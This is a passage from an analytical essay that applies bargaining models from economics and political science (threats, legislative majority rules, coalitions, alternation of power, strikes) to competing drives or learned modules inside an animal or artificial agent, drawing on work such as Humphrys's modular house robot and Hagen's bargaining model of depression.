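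The linear example shows what makes a threat useful. If the threats would leave the partners with d₁ and d₂, the first partner's share is

(1 + d₁ − d₂)/2

If carrying out a threat would lower the threatening partner's payoff by 0.1 and the other partner's by 0.3, the threat adds 0.1 to the threatening partner's share. Even a severe threat adds nothing if it would hurt both partners equally.

Chavas and Klein argue that a damaging threat gives the person who can make it more control, whether or not they carry it out. A household where the husband might be violent differs from one where he never would be, even if no violence occurs in either. Carrying out a threat shrinks what the household has to divide.

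Most items on their list don't require anyone to leave, so the model is more useful for drives than a divorce-threat model. But the other partner needs some reason to believe a threat when carrying it out would leave the threatener 0.1 worse off. A violent husband's temper or history may provide that reason. A drive would need something comparable, such as a fixed response to mistreatment built in by evolution or training. Whether drives have such responses is an empirical question.

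The fallback also affects which opportunities the parties take. Lundberg and Pollak (2001), in *Efficiency in Marriage*, consider a couple in which one spouse gets a better job offer in another city. Suppose their life together is worth 100 where they are, split equally, and would be worth 110 after a move. The move would raise one spouse's earnings and lower the other's, and the second spouse's share would drop to 40%, or 44, so that spouse prefers to stay and keep 50. Both would gain by moving and taking 55 each, but the spouse with the new job can't make a binding promise not to exploit the stronger position later.

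In their model the ambitious spouse can also go alone, so the couple may divorce when neither needed to. Two drives can't separate, but they could still miss the opportunity. For example, a richer feeding ground might offer an animal more food and more novelty, but weaken curiosity so much in any later conflict that curiosity would do better to block the move, if it could.

An uncooperative marriage also depends on rules that neither spouse makes, such as the customs that assign each spouse a sphere of responsibility. Pollak (2007), in *Family Bargaining and Taxes*, points out that spouses who would normally file a joint tax return cannot calculate their fallback payoffs without knowing how the state would tax them if they filed separately. Components may depend even more on rules they don't make, especially in an artificial agent with a built-in default action.

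### A legislature with no exit

Legislatures make those rules explicit. In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn published a model of an assembly that has to divide a budget. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, which passes if a majority votes for it. If it fails, another random draw picks the next proposer. Members cannot leave, and if they never agree, each gets a deadlock payoff of 0.

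Suppose that hunger, curiosity and thirst divide a day in this way. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each drive's payoff equal its share of the day. Before the draw the three are in the same position, so each can expect a third. A drive that votes down a proposal can expect a third in the next round, which is worth δ/3 now. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers δ/3 to one drive, keeps 1 − δ/3 and gives the remaining drive nothing. With δ = 0.9, the shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. (This assumes that members don't condition their votes on what happened in earlier rounds.)

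The drive that receives nothing has the same deadlock payoff as the other two and can vote no, but the proposal passes without its vote. Under a unanimity rule, the proposer would have to give δ/3 to each of the others, and the shares would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

Majority rule has a stranger effect when one drive does better than the others during a deadlock. In the two-party bargain of the previous section, a deadlock payoff of 0.4, received as 0.04 a round, raised its owner's share from about 0.5 to about 0.7. If hunger receives the same 0.04 a round in the three-drive legislature, with δ still at 0.9, a proposer must offer hunger 0.04 + 0.9h to win its vote, where h is the share hunger expects before the draw. To win the vote of curiosity or thirst, a proposer must offer 0.9k, where k is the share that each of them expects.

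If hunger's vote took a larger offer to win than the others' votes, curiosity and thirst would always seek each other's votes instead. Hunger would then get something only when it was the proposer, and its expected share would fall so far that its vote would take the smaller offer to win. If its vote took the smaller offer, both would always seek it, and the offer needed would rise. The offers needed to win each vote therefore settle at the same level. Hunger's expected share, h, and the expected share of each of the others, k, must also satisfy h + 2k = 1, which gives hunger 0.304 and each of the others 0.348. Under unanimity, every proposal needs hunger's vote, and its expected share rises to 0.6.

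| Rule | Hunger's deadlock payoff | Hunger's expected share | Expected share of each other drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Majority | 0.4 | 0.304 | 0.348 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Unanimity | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.200 |

So a good fallback can put a drive at a disadvantage, because it makes the drive harder to satisfy, and the others will tend to leave it out when they don't need its consent.

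Real budgets rarely vanish when a vote fails. In 1987 Dennis Epple and Michael Riordan proposed a model in which an assembly divides a new budget every period, and last period's division applies again if the members reject the new one. Each agreement therefore sets the fallback for the next period. An animal that returns to yesterday's routine whenever its drives conflict would be similar, and a drive that did well under that routine would have a better fallback today.

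But this kind of default doesn't protect a drive reliably. Suppose hunger had the whole of yesterday and curiosity makes today's proposal. If the proposal fails, yesterday's division applies again and thirst gets nothing, so thirst loses nothing by voting to give curiosity the whole day. Tomorrow's proposer can do the same to curiosity. Tasos Kalandrakis showed in 2004 that this can be an equilibrium, with each period's proposer taking everything. Other theorists have constructed equilibria in which all members share equally. In 2015 Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann proved that almost any division can persist as long as it gives something to at least a majority. So even if we knew that a mind falls back on habit, we would know little about how its drives divide the day.

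### Leaving a coalition without leaving the body

If an animal has only two drives, each can either cooperate with the other or not. A third drive gives each of them another possible partner. Hunger can end its arrangement with curiosity and make one with thirst, while all three remain in the same animal.

Ken Binmore analysed a problem of this kind in 1986. Three players can form three different pairs, and each pair has its own cake to divide. Only one pair can reach a deal, and the third player gets nothing. Nobody has any option outside the group, but when two players bargain, each one's outside option is what it could get from the third.

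Suppose hunger and curiosity can split a cake of size 1, curiosity and thirst a cake of 0.8, and hunger and thirst a cake of 0.6. If hunger gets 0.4, curiosity 0.6 and thirst 0.2, any pair that forms can give its two members exactly these amounts, and neither could do better by switching partners. Without thirst, hunger and curiosity would have split their cake equally, so the possibility of a deal with thirst gives curiosity an extra 0.1. The theory doesn't predict which pair will form. Binmore put that down to history or accident.

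A weak third party makes no difference. If thirst and curiosity could produce only 0.3 together, and thirst and hunger only 0.2, neither hunger nor curiosity could get as much from pairing with thirst as the 0.5 it gets from pairing with the other. This is the outside option principle again, except that the alternative is another partner inside the same body.

Unlike a worker quitting a job, a drive can't change partners alone. But the drive left out of the current deal gets nothing, so it should be willing to help. A more serious difficulty is that Binmore's result depends on how the drives make their offers. It holds if a player can set rival offers against each other. An employer who has to talk to applicants one at a time can't do that, and a threat to replace the current applicant is weak because the next one would bargain from the same position.

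Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, ask how a group should divide a benefit when some of its members could break away together. Their solution extends Nash's, which subtracts each individual's disagreement payoff and picks the division with the largest product of the resulting gains. They use what a coalition could get on its own only as a constraint, to rule out divisions that would lead it to break away.

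Suppose the three drives can produce 1 together. Hunger and curiosity could break away and produce 0.8, which they would split equally, but no other pair and no single drive could produce anything. An equal three-way division gives each drive 0.333, so hunger and curiosity would both gain by leaving for 0.4. To stop them, the group only has to satisfy one of them, since neither can break away without the other. The solution gives 0.4 to hunger and 0.3 to each of the others, or the same with hunger and curiosity swapped. If the pair could produce only 0.6, the division would stay equal. If instead hunger alone had a disagreement payoff of 0.3 and no pair could break away, hunger would get 0.533 and the others 0.233 each.

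Another of Vohra and Ray's examples is closer to life inside a body, because its parties are countries that share one planet. Each of three identical countries decides how much pollution to clean up. All three benefit equally from every unit, but only the country that does the work bears the cost. If all three cooperate, each gets about 3.46. If one drops out, the other two still do better by cooperating with each other (2.89 each) than by acting alone (2.67 each). They therefore keep cooperating, and the country that left gets about 3.50 because it cleans up less and still benefits from their work. No division of the total can give all three countries 3.50, so the three-way agreement fails even though it produces the highest total.

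The country gains by leaving the agreement because it can't leave the planet. A component could have the same kind of fallback if the others went on maintaining something it used. But the gain depends on how the others react. If one defection led the other two to give up as well, the defector would get 2.67 and the gain would disappear.

### Whether a mind has anything like a vote

Separate-spheres bargaining applies fairly well to components. It requires only that each component gets something definite while cooperation is suspended, and that the components can resume it. Coalition bargaining requires more, because there must be a rule that lets some components direct behaviour against the wishes of another, and the components must be able to offer each other something in return for support.

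The grid-world agent described earlier adds up its modules' values, so two modules that favour the same direction can outweigh a third. But one module can't offer another a larger share later in return for its support now, so no module has a coalition to leave.

In other minds, the strongest drive might simply win, in which case coalitions are useless and the other drives get whatever the winner leaves. Or every drive might be able to block an action, in which case the unanimity rows of the table apply and doing well in a deadlock is worth a great deal. Predicting how much a component's fallback is worth therefore requires finding out how many components it takes to settle what the agent does. An experimenter could look for this by checking whether two weak drives can override a strong one.

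Legislative rules also determine who makes the proposal. In the majority example, the proposer gets 0.7 of the day and the drive that supplies the second vote gets 0.3. A mind may have no rule for taking turns, and then the proposer's share would go to whichever drive gained control of behaviour first.

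## Taking control of behaviour

After breaking a compromise, a drive could most directly act by controlling the animal's behaviour alone. The animal eats all day when hunger is in control and explores when curiosity is. Unlike a member of a coalition, a drive needs no ally to do this, but another drive may take control the next day.

### Groups that cannot leave the country

Political economists study groups in a similar position, such as a social class or a region that can't emigrate as a whole but may hold power for a time and take what it likes. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul describe two parties that divide a fixed pie each period, with the party in power having the final say. Power passes between them by a Markov process, in which the chance of ruling next period depends only on the present political situation. Since neither party can make binding promises,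 the party in power shares only if sharing improves what it can expect later.

Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, add production. All the groups work, and then the group in power divides the output. An arrangement lasts only if it meets two conditions. For each group out of power:

value of the arrangement from today on ≥ δ × (value of the worst equilibrium from tomorrow on)

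For the group in power:

value of the arrangement from today on ≥ payoff from taking everything today + δ × (value of the worst equilibrium from tomorrow on)

The first is an ordinary participation constraint. A group that refuses does no work, receives nothing today and accepts whatever follows from tomorrow on. The second has an extra term for what the rulers can seize. Kocherlakota's lucky farmer faces a condition of the same form, except that the farmer keeps their own harvest, while the rulers take what everybody has made.

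In the worst equilibrium, the groups out of power stop working, and the ruling group lives on its own output. Nothing anyone does in this model changes who rules next, so each group is guaranteed at least that much whenever its turn comes.

### Two drives taking turns

Suppose that after a breach, control falls to hunger with probability p each day, whatever happened the day before, and otherwise to curiosity. The drive in control takes the whole day, for a payoff of 1, and the other gets 0. Hunger can then expect p a day, so v = p. With a daily payoff of c from the compromise, hunger's two conditions are:

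- in control: c/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + δp/(1 − δ)
- not in control: c/(1 − δ) ≥ 0 + δp/(1 − δ)

The second condition holds whenever the first does, because a drive that isn't in control can't seize anything. The first condition is the one from the original two-drive example with p in place of v, so an equal split requires δ ≥ 0.293/(1 − p).

As in the earlier table, the minimum δ is 0.586 if each drive gets control half the time, and 0.732 for hunger if it gets control 60% of the time. Curiosity, with the other 40%, would keep the deal at a δ as low as 0.488, so the stronger drive determines whether the deal survives. Once p exceeds 0.707, no δ below 1 is high enough, because hunger does better with a probability p of controlling each whole day than with control of half of every day.

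An unequal deal between hunger and curiosity may still work, even when one drive is much stronger, because both prefer a steady share of the day to a gamble between all of it and nothing. If p is 0.75 and δ is 0.9, hunger will keep any arrangement that gives it at least 60% of the day, and curiosity will accept any that gives it at least 11%.

In the two-drive example, a rule against taking everything makes an equal split harder to sustain. Suppose the drive out of control always keeps a tenth of the day, even after a breach. With p at 0.5, each drive can expect 0.632 a day once cooperation ends, instead of 0.5. The temptation falls from 1 to 0.949, but the fallback improves by more, so the δ needed for an equal split rises from 0.586 to 0.764. *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the published version of the work by Dixit and his co-authors, similarly shows that constitutional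 supermajority rules meant to restrain the party in power can lead to less compromise.

### Why long spells in control make compromise harder

The value p = 0.5 could describe an animal whose drives take control on alternate days or one whose drives each keep control for ten days at a time. A political argument associated with the economist Mancur Olson supports the longer spells, since a dictator who expects to stay in power has more reason to look after the country than a "roving bandit" does.

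Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the opposite holds in their model. Losing power soon need not make a group impatient, because it can go on receiving its share of consumption while another group rules. The argument rules this out by assuming that nobody can reward rulers once they have lost power. Long spells in power do, however, raise the payoff from a breach, since a group that takes everything today will probably still be in power tomorrow.

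The effect on the two drives is large. In every row of this table, each drive controls half of all days in the long run.

| Chance that the drive in control keeps it tomorrow | Average spell in control | Smallest δ at which the equal split lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 0.414 |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 0.586 |
| 0.8 | 5 days | 0.780 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 0.876 |

When δ is too low for an equal split, the drives can still make a deal that favours whichever is in control. With five-day spells and a δ of 0.7, for example, the drive in control must get about 67% of the day, and the shares swap when control changes. This resembles what Acemoglu and colleagues find for impatient groups, whose consumption never stops fluctuating. In their model, the groups out of power also produce less than is efficient, because a smaller output gives the rulers less to seize.

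Long spells in power can even hurt the group that currently holds it. If that group already gets most of the output, its rival will have a strong reason to break the arrangement when it comes to power, and a long spell in which to benefit from doing so. The arrangement must then promise the rival more.

In the model by Dixit and colleagues, a party's share depends both on its present strength and on whether it has been stronger at any point since it last came to power. Similarly, in the wage contracts of Thomas and Worrall, a raise that a worker won when outside wages were high remains in place after those wages fall. To infer a drive's fallback from its share of the day, an observer would therefore need to know the history too.

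### Fighting for the controls

So far, taking control has used no resources. *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) starts from the observation that walking out is a special case. Parties who keep dealing with each other after a disagreement have to settle it somehow, and they often fight.

In their example of such a fight, two parties put effort into winning a prize of 1. If hunger and curiosity are the parties and the prize is the day, hunger wins with probability

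σ₁r₁/(σ₁r₁ + σ₂r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the efforts of hunger and curiosity, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their strengths, which add up to 1. An effort of r costs r^α/α, with α greater than 2. When each drive does the best it can against the other, both make the same effort. Hunger's chance of winning then equals its strength, and its expected payoff is

v = σ₁ − σ₁σ₂/α

With α at 2.5 and equal strengths, each drive wins half the time and loses 0.1 a day in the struggle. That lowers v from 0.5 to 0.4, and the δ needed for an equal split falls from 0.586 to 0.488. If hunger has a strength of 0.7, its fallback is 0.616 and it needs a δ of 0.763, compared with 0.976 if taking control involved no loss. In an animal, the loss might come from dithering, as when it starts towards the food, turns back to look at something unfamiliar, and gets little out of either.

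A contest of this kind is also a credible fallback. When John Nash extended his bargaining theory in 1953 to let the parties choose their threats, he needed an umpire to make them carry the threats out. Esteban and Sákovics need no umpire, because once talks fail, each party fights only as hard as serves its own interests.

Esteban and Sákovics also argue that the contest should affect how the parties divide the gains from peace. Two siblings are splitting an inheritance of ten euros. If they went to court, legal fees would take seven, the sibling with the better lawyer would get two and the other would get one. Under the Nash bargaining solution they would settle on 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics reason that the siblings can first agree on the two and the one, which leaves seven in dispute. If a fight over the seven would again bring the stronger sibling two and the weaker sibling one,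 they can agree on those amounts too. Repeating the argument takes them to 6.67 and 3.33, so the stronger sibling gets twice as much as the weaker.

The argument requires a partial agreement to hold during a later fight over the rest. Countries at war sometimes respect limits on which weapons they use. Similarly, hunger and curiosity would have to keep an agreement about the morning while fighting over the afternoon, and if they can't, the argument fails at its first step. For drives, the contest is more useful as a way of calculating v than as a theory of how they would divide the day.

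### What decides which drive acts

The political models take p, the probability of gaining power, as given. In an artificial agent, a programmer has to write the rule that selects each action, so we can see where p comes from.

Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared several such rules in a simulated house robot. The robot had to vacuum dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. Separate modules learned most of these tasks. Each module estimated a Q-value for every move, which is the module's expected total reward after that move, with later rewards counting for less.

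Under the simplest rule, the robot obeys the module with the highest Q-value. Under Humphrys's alternative, W-learning, it obeys the module that would lose most if the robot took another module's action instead. Suppose that one move is worth 1.1 to hunger and nothing to curiosity, while another is worth 1 to hunger and 0.9 to curiosity. The first rule selects hunger's move, but W-learning selects curiosity's, because curiosity would otherwise lose 0.9 and hunger loses only 0.1. A module learns its W-value, the size of its loss, from what happens when the robot obeys another module, and a module that keeps losing badly in some situation will eventually take control in that situation.

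| How the robot chose its moves | Best score per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner with a single combined reward | 6.3 |
| Hand-written order of priorities | 8.6 |
| A learned switch that picks which module to obey | 13.6 |
| Highest Q-value acts | 15.3 |
| Largest loss acts (three versions) | 13.4, 14.9 and 18.2 |

In the version that scored 18.2, the modules compared their losses at every step. Humphrys concluded that selfish modules can serve the whole robot well. The scores are weaker evidence about the rules themselves, because an evolutionary search had adjusted the size of each module's reward for the methods in the last two rows but not for the others.

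A module whose reward for success is 1 wins more often than an otherwise identical module whose reward is 0.1, because it has more reward at stake. The search raised or lowered these rewards until the robot as a whole did well. So p, a module's chance of control after a breach, would depend partly on a reward set from outside the module for the robot's benefit.

Which drive gets control would also depend on the situation, and this affects what control is worth. Suppose that each day is urgent for one of the two drives, that each drive has equally many urgent days, and that a share s of the day is worth 1.4√s to the urgent drive and 0.6√s to the other. If a coin toss settled control after a breach, each drive could expect 0.5 a day. If the drive with more to lose always gets control, each can expect 0.7, because its turns come on the days when it values them most. An equal split brings each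 drive 0.707 on average, which is barely more, so the δ needed to sustain it rises from 0.664 with the coin toss to 0.983. The drives would do better to agree that the urgent one gets 85% of the day, which brings each 0.762 on average and needs a δ of only 0.640.

A good arbitration rule therefore achieves some of what a compromise would and makes some compromises pointless, but it doesn't make the modules cooperate. The modules in Humphrys's *Action Selection in a hypothetical house robot* have "no explicit concept of cooperation", and a module that wins control never holds back to get better treatment later. The robot's modules have fallbacks, but no agreement for those fallbacks to support.

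### Adding up the drives' values

The other main rule, used in the grid-world agent, is to make the move with the highest summed Q-value. No module is ever in control under this rule, though one may have more influence than the others. Humphrys described the rule without testing it, and expected it to sacrifice minorities. If one move would give hunger 0.9 and the alternative would give curiosity and thirst 0.6 each, W-learning makes the move hunger prefers, while the summing rule chooses the alternative because its total is higher. He worried in particular about a module that had to act now or lose its goal for good, since the majority could still outweigh it.

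The reward formula that Dulberg and colleagues gave the grid-world agent partly answers this worry. Each module's need is the square of the distance between its level and the set point, and its reward is the reduction in that need. Closing a gap of 4 by 0.1 gives a reward of 0.79, while closing a gap of 1 by the same amount gives 0.19. A neglected module therefore gains influence as its level falls. If we ignore later rewards and assume that each move does the same amount of good, the module can outweigh two others that both oppose it once its gap is more than about twice theirs.

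This limits how badly a module can fare against the others, without any agreement or threat. It also makes the fallback worse at first and better later, since a drive that broke a compromise might lose for several days before its need grew enough to win.

The protection depends on the needs responding to what the agent does. In the frozen-level test, the experimenters held one level at 20, far above its set point of 5. No move could reduce that need, so the module received no reward and had no basis for favouring any direction.

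A later study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), ran simulations in a wider range of environments. The modular agents coped better when the environment changed and kept regulating themselves well as the number of needs grew. The study attributes these advantages to the exploration caused by conflict between modules and to the simpler picture of the world each module can learn. The results are good evidence that an agent can function well while its drives compete without agreement.

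### Takeovers that no drive chooses

In the political models, a group in power decides whether to seize everything, but a human craving may take over without any such decision. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) models a drug user who considers every option and its consequences when in a "cold" mode, but always takes the drug when in a "hot" mode, whatever their preferences. Cues such as a familiar place can trigger the hot mode, and past use makes this more likely.

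Some evidence fits the idea of a trigger. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. Soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less after coming home than other young male addicts, plausibly because they met fewer reminders of the drug. Other evidence suggests that takeovers are not entirely automatic. A recovering addict who is having a craving is less likely to give in if somebody mentions the consequences, even though the addict already knows them.

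If a takeover is a triggered event, the condition for the drive in control no longer applies to it. A triggered takeover involves no weighing of today's gain against tomorrow's loss, so punishment cannot deter it, however high δ is. The rest of the agent can still make the trigger rarer, as addicts do when they check into clinics and avoid old haunts. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), the published version of the work, takes it as a basic premise that people manage their own susceptibility in this way.

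A compromise can survive occasional takeovers. Suppose hunger takes control on one day in ten, at random, whether or not there is a deal. Suppose also that after a deal fails, a coin toss decides who controls each of the other days. Curiosity would then need a δ of 0.611 to keep an equal split of those other days, up from 0.586 without takeovers. But curiosity would have to respond differently to a triggered takeover and a deliberate breach. If it ended the deal after either, the deal would last about ten days.

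Craving and hunger also differ, more awkwardly, in what strengthens them. In the grid-world agent, neglect makes a module stronger. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, indulgence makes the hot mode more likely, so every concession to the craving improves its later bargaining position. In 1996, James Fearon studied bargaining over things that confer power and, according to Esteban and Sákovics, found that demands gradually increase. A drug user who tried to contain a craving by allowing one evening of use a week might face the same pattern.

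Takeovers can also be partial. In the economist Pennesi's model, a cue arouses a hot self and gives it more weight in the decision, which is closer to the summing rule than to a complete takeover.

### Whether a turn at the controls is enough

A drive that threatens to take a turn controlling behaviour easily meets the condition that it would carry out its threat. Hunger would eat all day anyway if it had control, so it loses nothing by following through. Permanent fighting would still be open to renegotiation. The earlier remedy, in which the offender gives up the next day, requires a drive to hold back while it has control.

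Whether a drive can bring about the fallback by itself depends on the arbitration rule. Under W-learning, a drive can take control without the others' agreement, but only if it has more to lose than any other. Under the summing rule, its preferred action is chosen only if the others don't outweigh it. Triggered takeovers don't require agreement either, but a drive can't start one at will. They also occur whether or not the other drives have kept to a deal, so they protect a drive against bad treatment only if bad treatment makes them more frequent.

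The value of the fallback should be measurable. In an artificial agent, an experimenter could switch off whatever maintains the compromise, leave the arbitration rule running and record what each module gets. This is harder in an animal, because its ordinary behaviour may already reflect a compromise. If it does, counting how often a hungry animal eats would measure hunger's share under the compromise rather than its share without one.

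A component that loses control may not keep regaining it. The political models assume that control returns, and Acemoglu and colleagues list the sources of power as a subject for future work. Related models suggest that this assumption matters. Cunha and Ornelas, in *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, find that competition between parties supports compromise when a government can't bind its successors, but that the result changes when it can issue debt. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *Political Economy in a Changing World* (2015), the possibility that radicals will seize power can lead to repression of more moderate groups.

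A drive could entrench itself without any strategy. If hunger keeps an animal in a rich feeding patch where nothing unfamiliar appears, nothing arouses its curiosity, and curiosity's p falls towards zero. In the grid-world agent this can't go on for long, because a neglected need keeps growing, but a drive that depends on outside cues lacks that protection.

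## Withholding effort

A drive that never controls behaviour may still supply something the other drives need. A student who has resolved to study every evening also needs alertness, which the resolution doesn't produce. If whatever produces it stops, the student still sits at the desk but rereads the same page without taking it in.

Withholding effort creates a kind of deadlock, because the component stays in the agent. Workers on strike haven't left the firm either, and economists have worked out what a stoppage is worth to them.

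### What strikers live on

Workers' income during a strike depends on whether they can find other work in the meantime. Cramton and Tracy explain in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* that those who can't depend on unemployment insurance, welfare and strike benefits. In the earlier example of alternating offers, an income worth 0.4 over an endless deadlock raised the recipient's share of a benefit of 1 from 0.5 to 0.7. Strike benefits can't last through an endless deadlock, though, because strike funds run out.

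Barth (1991), in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, added this limit to the model. A union and a firm take turns to make offers, and each refusal means another round in which the firm earns nothing and the union collects strike pay, until the fund is empty. Barth solves the game from the end. Once the fund is empty, the workers can expect half the benefit, or their outside option if that is better. In the last round with strike pay, the firm has to offer at least the discounted value of that outcome plus one round's pay. Working back to the start, with very short rounds, gives

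workers' share = (1 − w) × 0.7 + w × (their share once the fund is empty)

where w is the weight, seen from today, of a payoff that arrives when the fund runs out.

| How long strike pay lasts | Share with an outside option of 0.6 | Share with no outside option |
|---|---|---|
| For ever (w = 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Until payoffs count half as much as today's (w = 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| No strike pay (w = 1) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

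The outside option matters once the fund can run out. A component has no outside option, so the last column applies to it. Anything it gains above an equal share depends on how much it receives during a stoppage and for how long.

In Barth's model, the two sides settle at once, so the threat of a strike changes the wage without a strike taking place. The exception is when strike pay exceeds what production would have earned, because the two sides together then do better by stopping work. Strikes may also occur without this condition. In the model in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, the union decides each period whether to strike, and some equilibria have several periods of strikes before an agreement, even though both sides are rational and know everything relevant.

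A union can also keep working under the expired contract while it bargains. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes*, modelled the choice between this and a strike, and tested the model on American contract negotiations from 1970 to 1989. The model predicts more strikes when unemployment is low or when real wages fell during the previous contract, and they found empirical support for this. We should expect this pattern if strikers care about what they can live on during a strike and what they give up by striking.

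### A drive that loses little by stopping

Suppose a rest drive and a work drive agree to share each day of an animal's life equally. As before, an equal split is worth 0.707 a day to each, and seizing a whole day is worth 1 to the drive that seizes it. The rest drive can break the agreement by keeping the animal in its burrow all day, and the work drive can break it by keeping the animal out foraging all day. After either breaks it, each drive withholds what the other needs, and the animal mostly lies about hungry, which is worth 0.6 a day to the rest drive and 0.1 to the work drive.

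By the earlier formula, the work drive will keep to an equal split if δ is at least 0.325, but the rest drive needs a δ of at least 0.732. The work drive would accept much less than half the day to avoid a stoppage, but the rest drive loses only about 0.1 a day during a stoppage, so the deal has to satisfy the rest drive.

At a δ of 0.5, for instance, the rest drive must get at least 64% of the day and the work drive at least 30%, which leaves little to bargain over. If the drives used the Nash bargaining solution with fallbacks of 0.6 and 0.1, the rest drive would get about 73%. That split needs a δ of only 0.534, because the rest drive gains less by seizing a day that is already mostly its own. The work drive now has the stronger incentive to break the deal.

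The animal's strike fund is its body fat. If a stoppage is worth 0.6 a day to the rest drive for five days and nothing after that, the δ needed for an equal split falls from 0.732 to 0.634. (If the animal went on lying there it would die, but that is a different fallback.)

This argument assumes that the other drives need what the drive withholds. In the grid-world agent described earlier, a module contributes only its values for the possible moves. If it set them all to zero, the remaining modules would steer the agent without it and probably do better for themselves, so they would have no reason to offer it concessions.

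### Depression as a strike between people

The best-developed strike theory in psychology concerns whole people and their families, not drives inside one person. *The Bargaining Model of Depression* (Hagen, 2003) suggests that major depression works somewhat like a labour strike. When other people benefit from someone's efforts and that person does not, losing interest in almost everything puts those benefits at risk and gives the others a reason to offer better terms. The person doesn't have to plan this or be aware of it. For example, a mother who gets too little help with a newborn might become depressed and do less for the baby, so that her husband and family have to do more.

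The theory also explains why the stoppage has to happen, even though Barth's parties could settle without one. Suppose a family can't tell whether a relative who asks for help is in serious trouble. Ordinary life is worth 0.8 a month to a relative who is doing well and 0.2 to one who is not, so by withdrawing from it for two months, the relative who is doing well loses 1.6 and the other loses 0.4. If the family would respond with help worth 1, withdrawing is worthwhile only for the relative who is doing badly, so the family can treat it as evidence of need. Crying is weaker evidence because both would lose about the same by doing it.

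Hagen and Syme point out in *Credible sadness, coercive sadness* that withholding effort often fails when the others can easily find a new partner. A father can't find another mother for his newborn, and even college students have to put up with a depressed roommate for a few months. The model therefore suits relationships without an exit, provided the person who withdraws is also hard to replace.

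Some of the evidence fits well. Hagen and Syme report that early studies found at least one adverse event behind about 80% of cases of depression, and that depression is closely associated with conflict and anger. Depressed American workers lost 5.6 hours of productive time a week, compared with 1.5 for workers in general, and 81% of the loss came from doing less while at work. In one study of distressed marriages, a wife's depressive behaviour reduced her husband's aggression in the moments that followed.

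Gaffney, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Depression and suicidality as evolved credible signals of need in social conflicts*, tested the idea that costly signals are more believable. They asked 1,240 people in the United States and India to imagine that someone with a possible motive to lie, such as a daughter who disliked her parent's new partner, came to them with a serious claim. Participants then read that the person had either repeated the request or also shown distress, which ranged in severity from crying to depression and beyond. As predicted, more severe distress increased both belief, by up to 21 points on a 100-point scale, and willingness to help, by up to 27. Not all psychiatric symptoms had this effect. In a pilot study, symptoms of schizophrenia made people much less inclined to believe the story.

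The bargaining model also predicts that physically strong people can get their way through anger and have less need of depression. Hagen and Rosenström (2016), in *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, analysed a survey of about 4,200 American adults and estimated that grip strength accounted for 63% of the difference in depression between women and men. The confidence interval ran from 10% to 150%, the effect was no longer significant after controlling for health, and the survey did not measure conflict. A replication, *Strength is negatively associated with depression*, also found that strength accounts for some of the difference.

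Critics ask why a mechanism for getting help would drive helpers away, as depression often does. Hagen and his co-authors reply that anger is also unpleasant, and gets results for that reason. The psychologists Soper and Shackelford object that people often hide severe distress, which would be odd if it were a signal, and that answers about imaginary people are not observations of real behaviour. In *Response to: "Are depression and suicidality evolved signals? Evidently, no"* (2023), Gaffney, Adams and colleagues cite evidence that many people do communicate severe distress. They accept the objection about imaginary people, and concede that nobody has yet proved that the benefits of depression and suicidality outweighed the harms during human evolution.

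That concession matters because most of the other evidence also fits the mainstream view that depression is an illness. Conflict could bring on an illness, and relatives could be kind to someone who is ill. Hagen and Syme show that life often improves shortly before people recover, but they acknowledge that the depression may not have contributed to the improvement.

For this theory to apply inside an agent, one component would have to depend on another's contribution and respond to its loss by treating the other better, as family members do. The other component would also need a reason to stop contributing. In families, the reason is private information, since relatives can't see how badly off someone is. It is less clear that one part of a brain has to stop contributing to convince another that it is badly off, though parts of a brain don't automatically have access to everything the other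 parts register.

### Willpower as credit

Anna Salamon (2024), in *Ayn Rand's model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout*, describes something closer to an internal strike. Her "toy model" divides a person into a conscious planner, who thinks in words, and more basic visceral processes, which by default go for a walk when restless and eat when hungry. The planner can get them to do things that seem pointless to them, such as going on a series of disappointing first dates. This uses up willpower, which in the model is the trust the planner has earned. If the dates lead to a good relationship, the planner gains more trust than it used. If too many plans fail, the trust runs out and the visceral processes stop following the planner's suggestions, which Salamon identifies with burnout.

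The model includes the stoppage income that an internal strike requires. After burnout, the visceral processes still get their walks and meals, while the planner gets almost nothing done. The visceral processes are in a position like that of the rest drive, with 0.6, and the planner is in one like that of the work drive, with 0.1. For long-term cooperation, the planner has to make plans that benefit the visceral processes too.

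But credit can run out even if the planner has done nothing wrong. Suppose it starts with 10 units, each date uses 3, and one date in four leads to a relationship that returns 15. The plan is a good one, since a date returns 3.75 on average. But the planner only has enough credit for three dates, and there is a 42% chance that all three fail. If they do, the visceral processes refuse a fourth, perhaps because they have learned to expect little from the planner's suggestions and not to punish it.

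Salamon calls the model oversimplified and says only that at least a couple of people have found it useful. In a later comment she adds that it leaves out how the parts of this inner economy come together into a "me". The model is a clear hypothesis, but its support so far is anecdotal.

### When one lapse leads to another

The psychiatrist George Ainslie set out a more developed theory in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). His parties are successive motives, such as tonight's wish to stay up late and tomorrow's wish to have slept. They conflict because people and other animals tend to discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over each later one.

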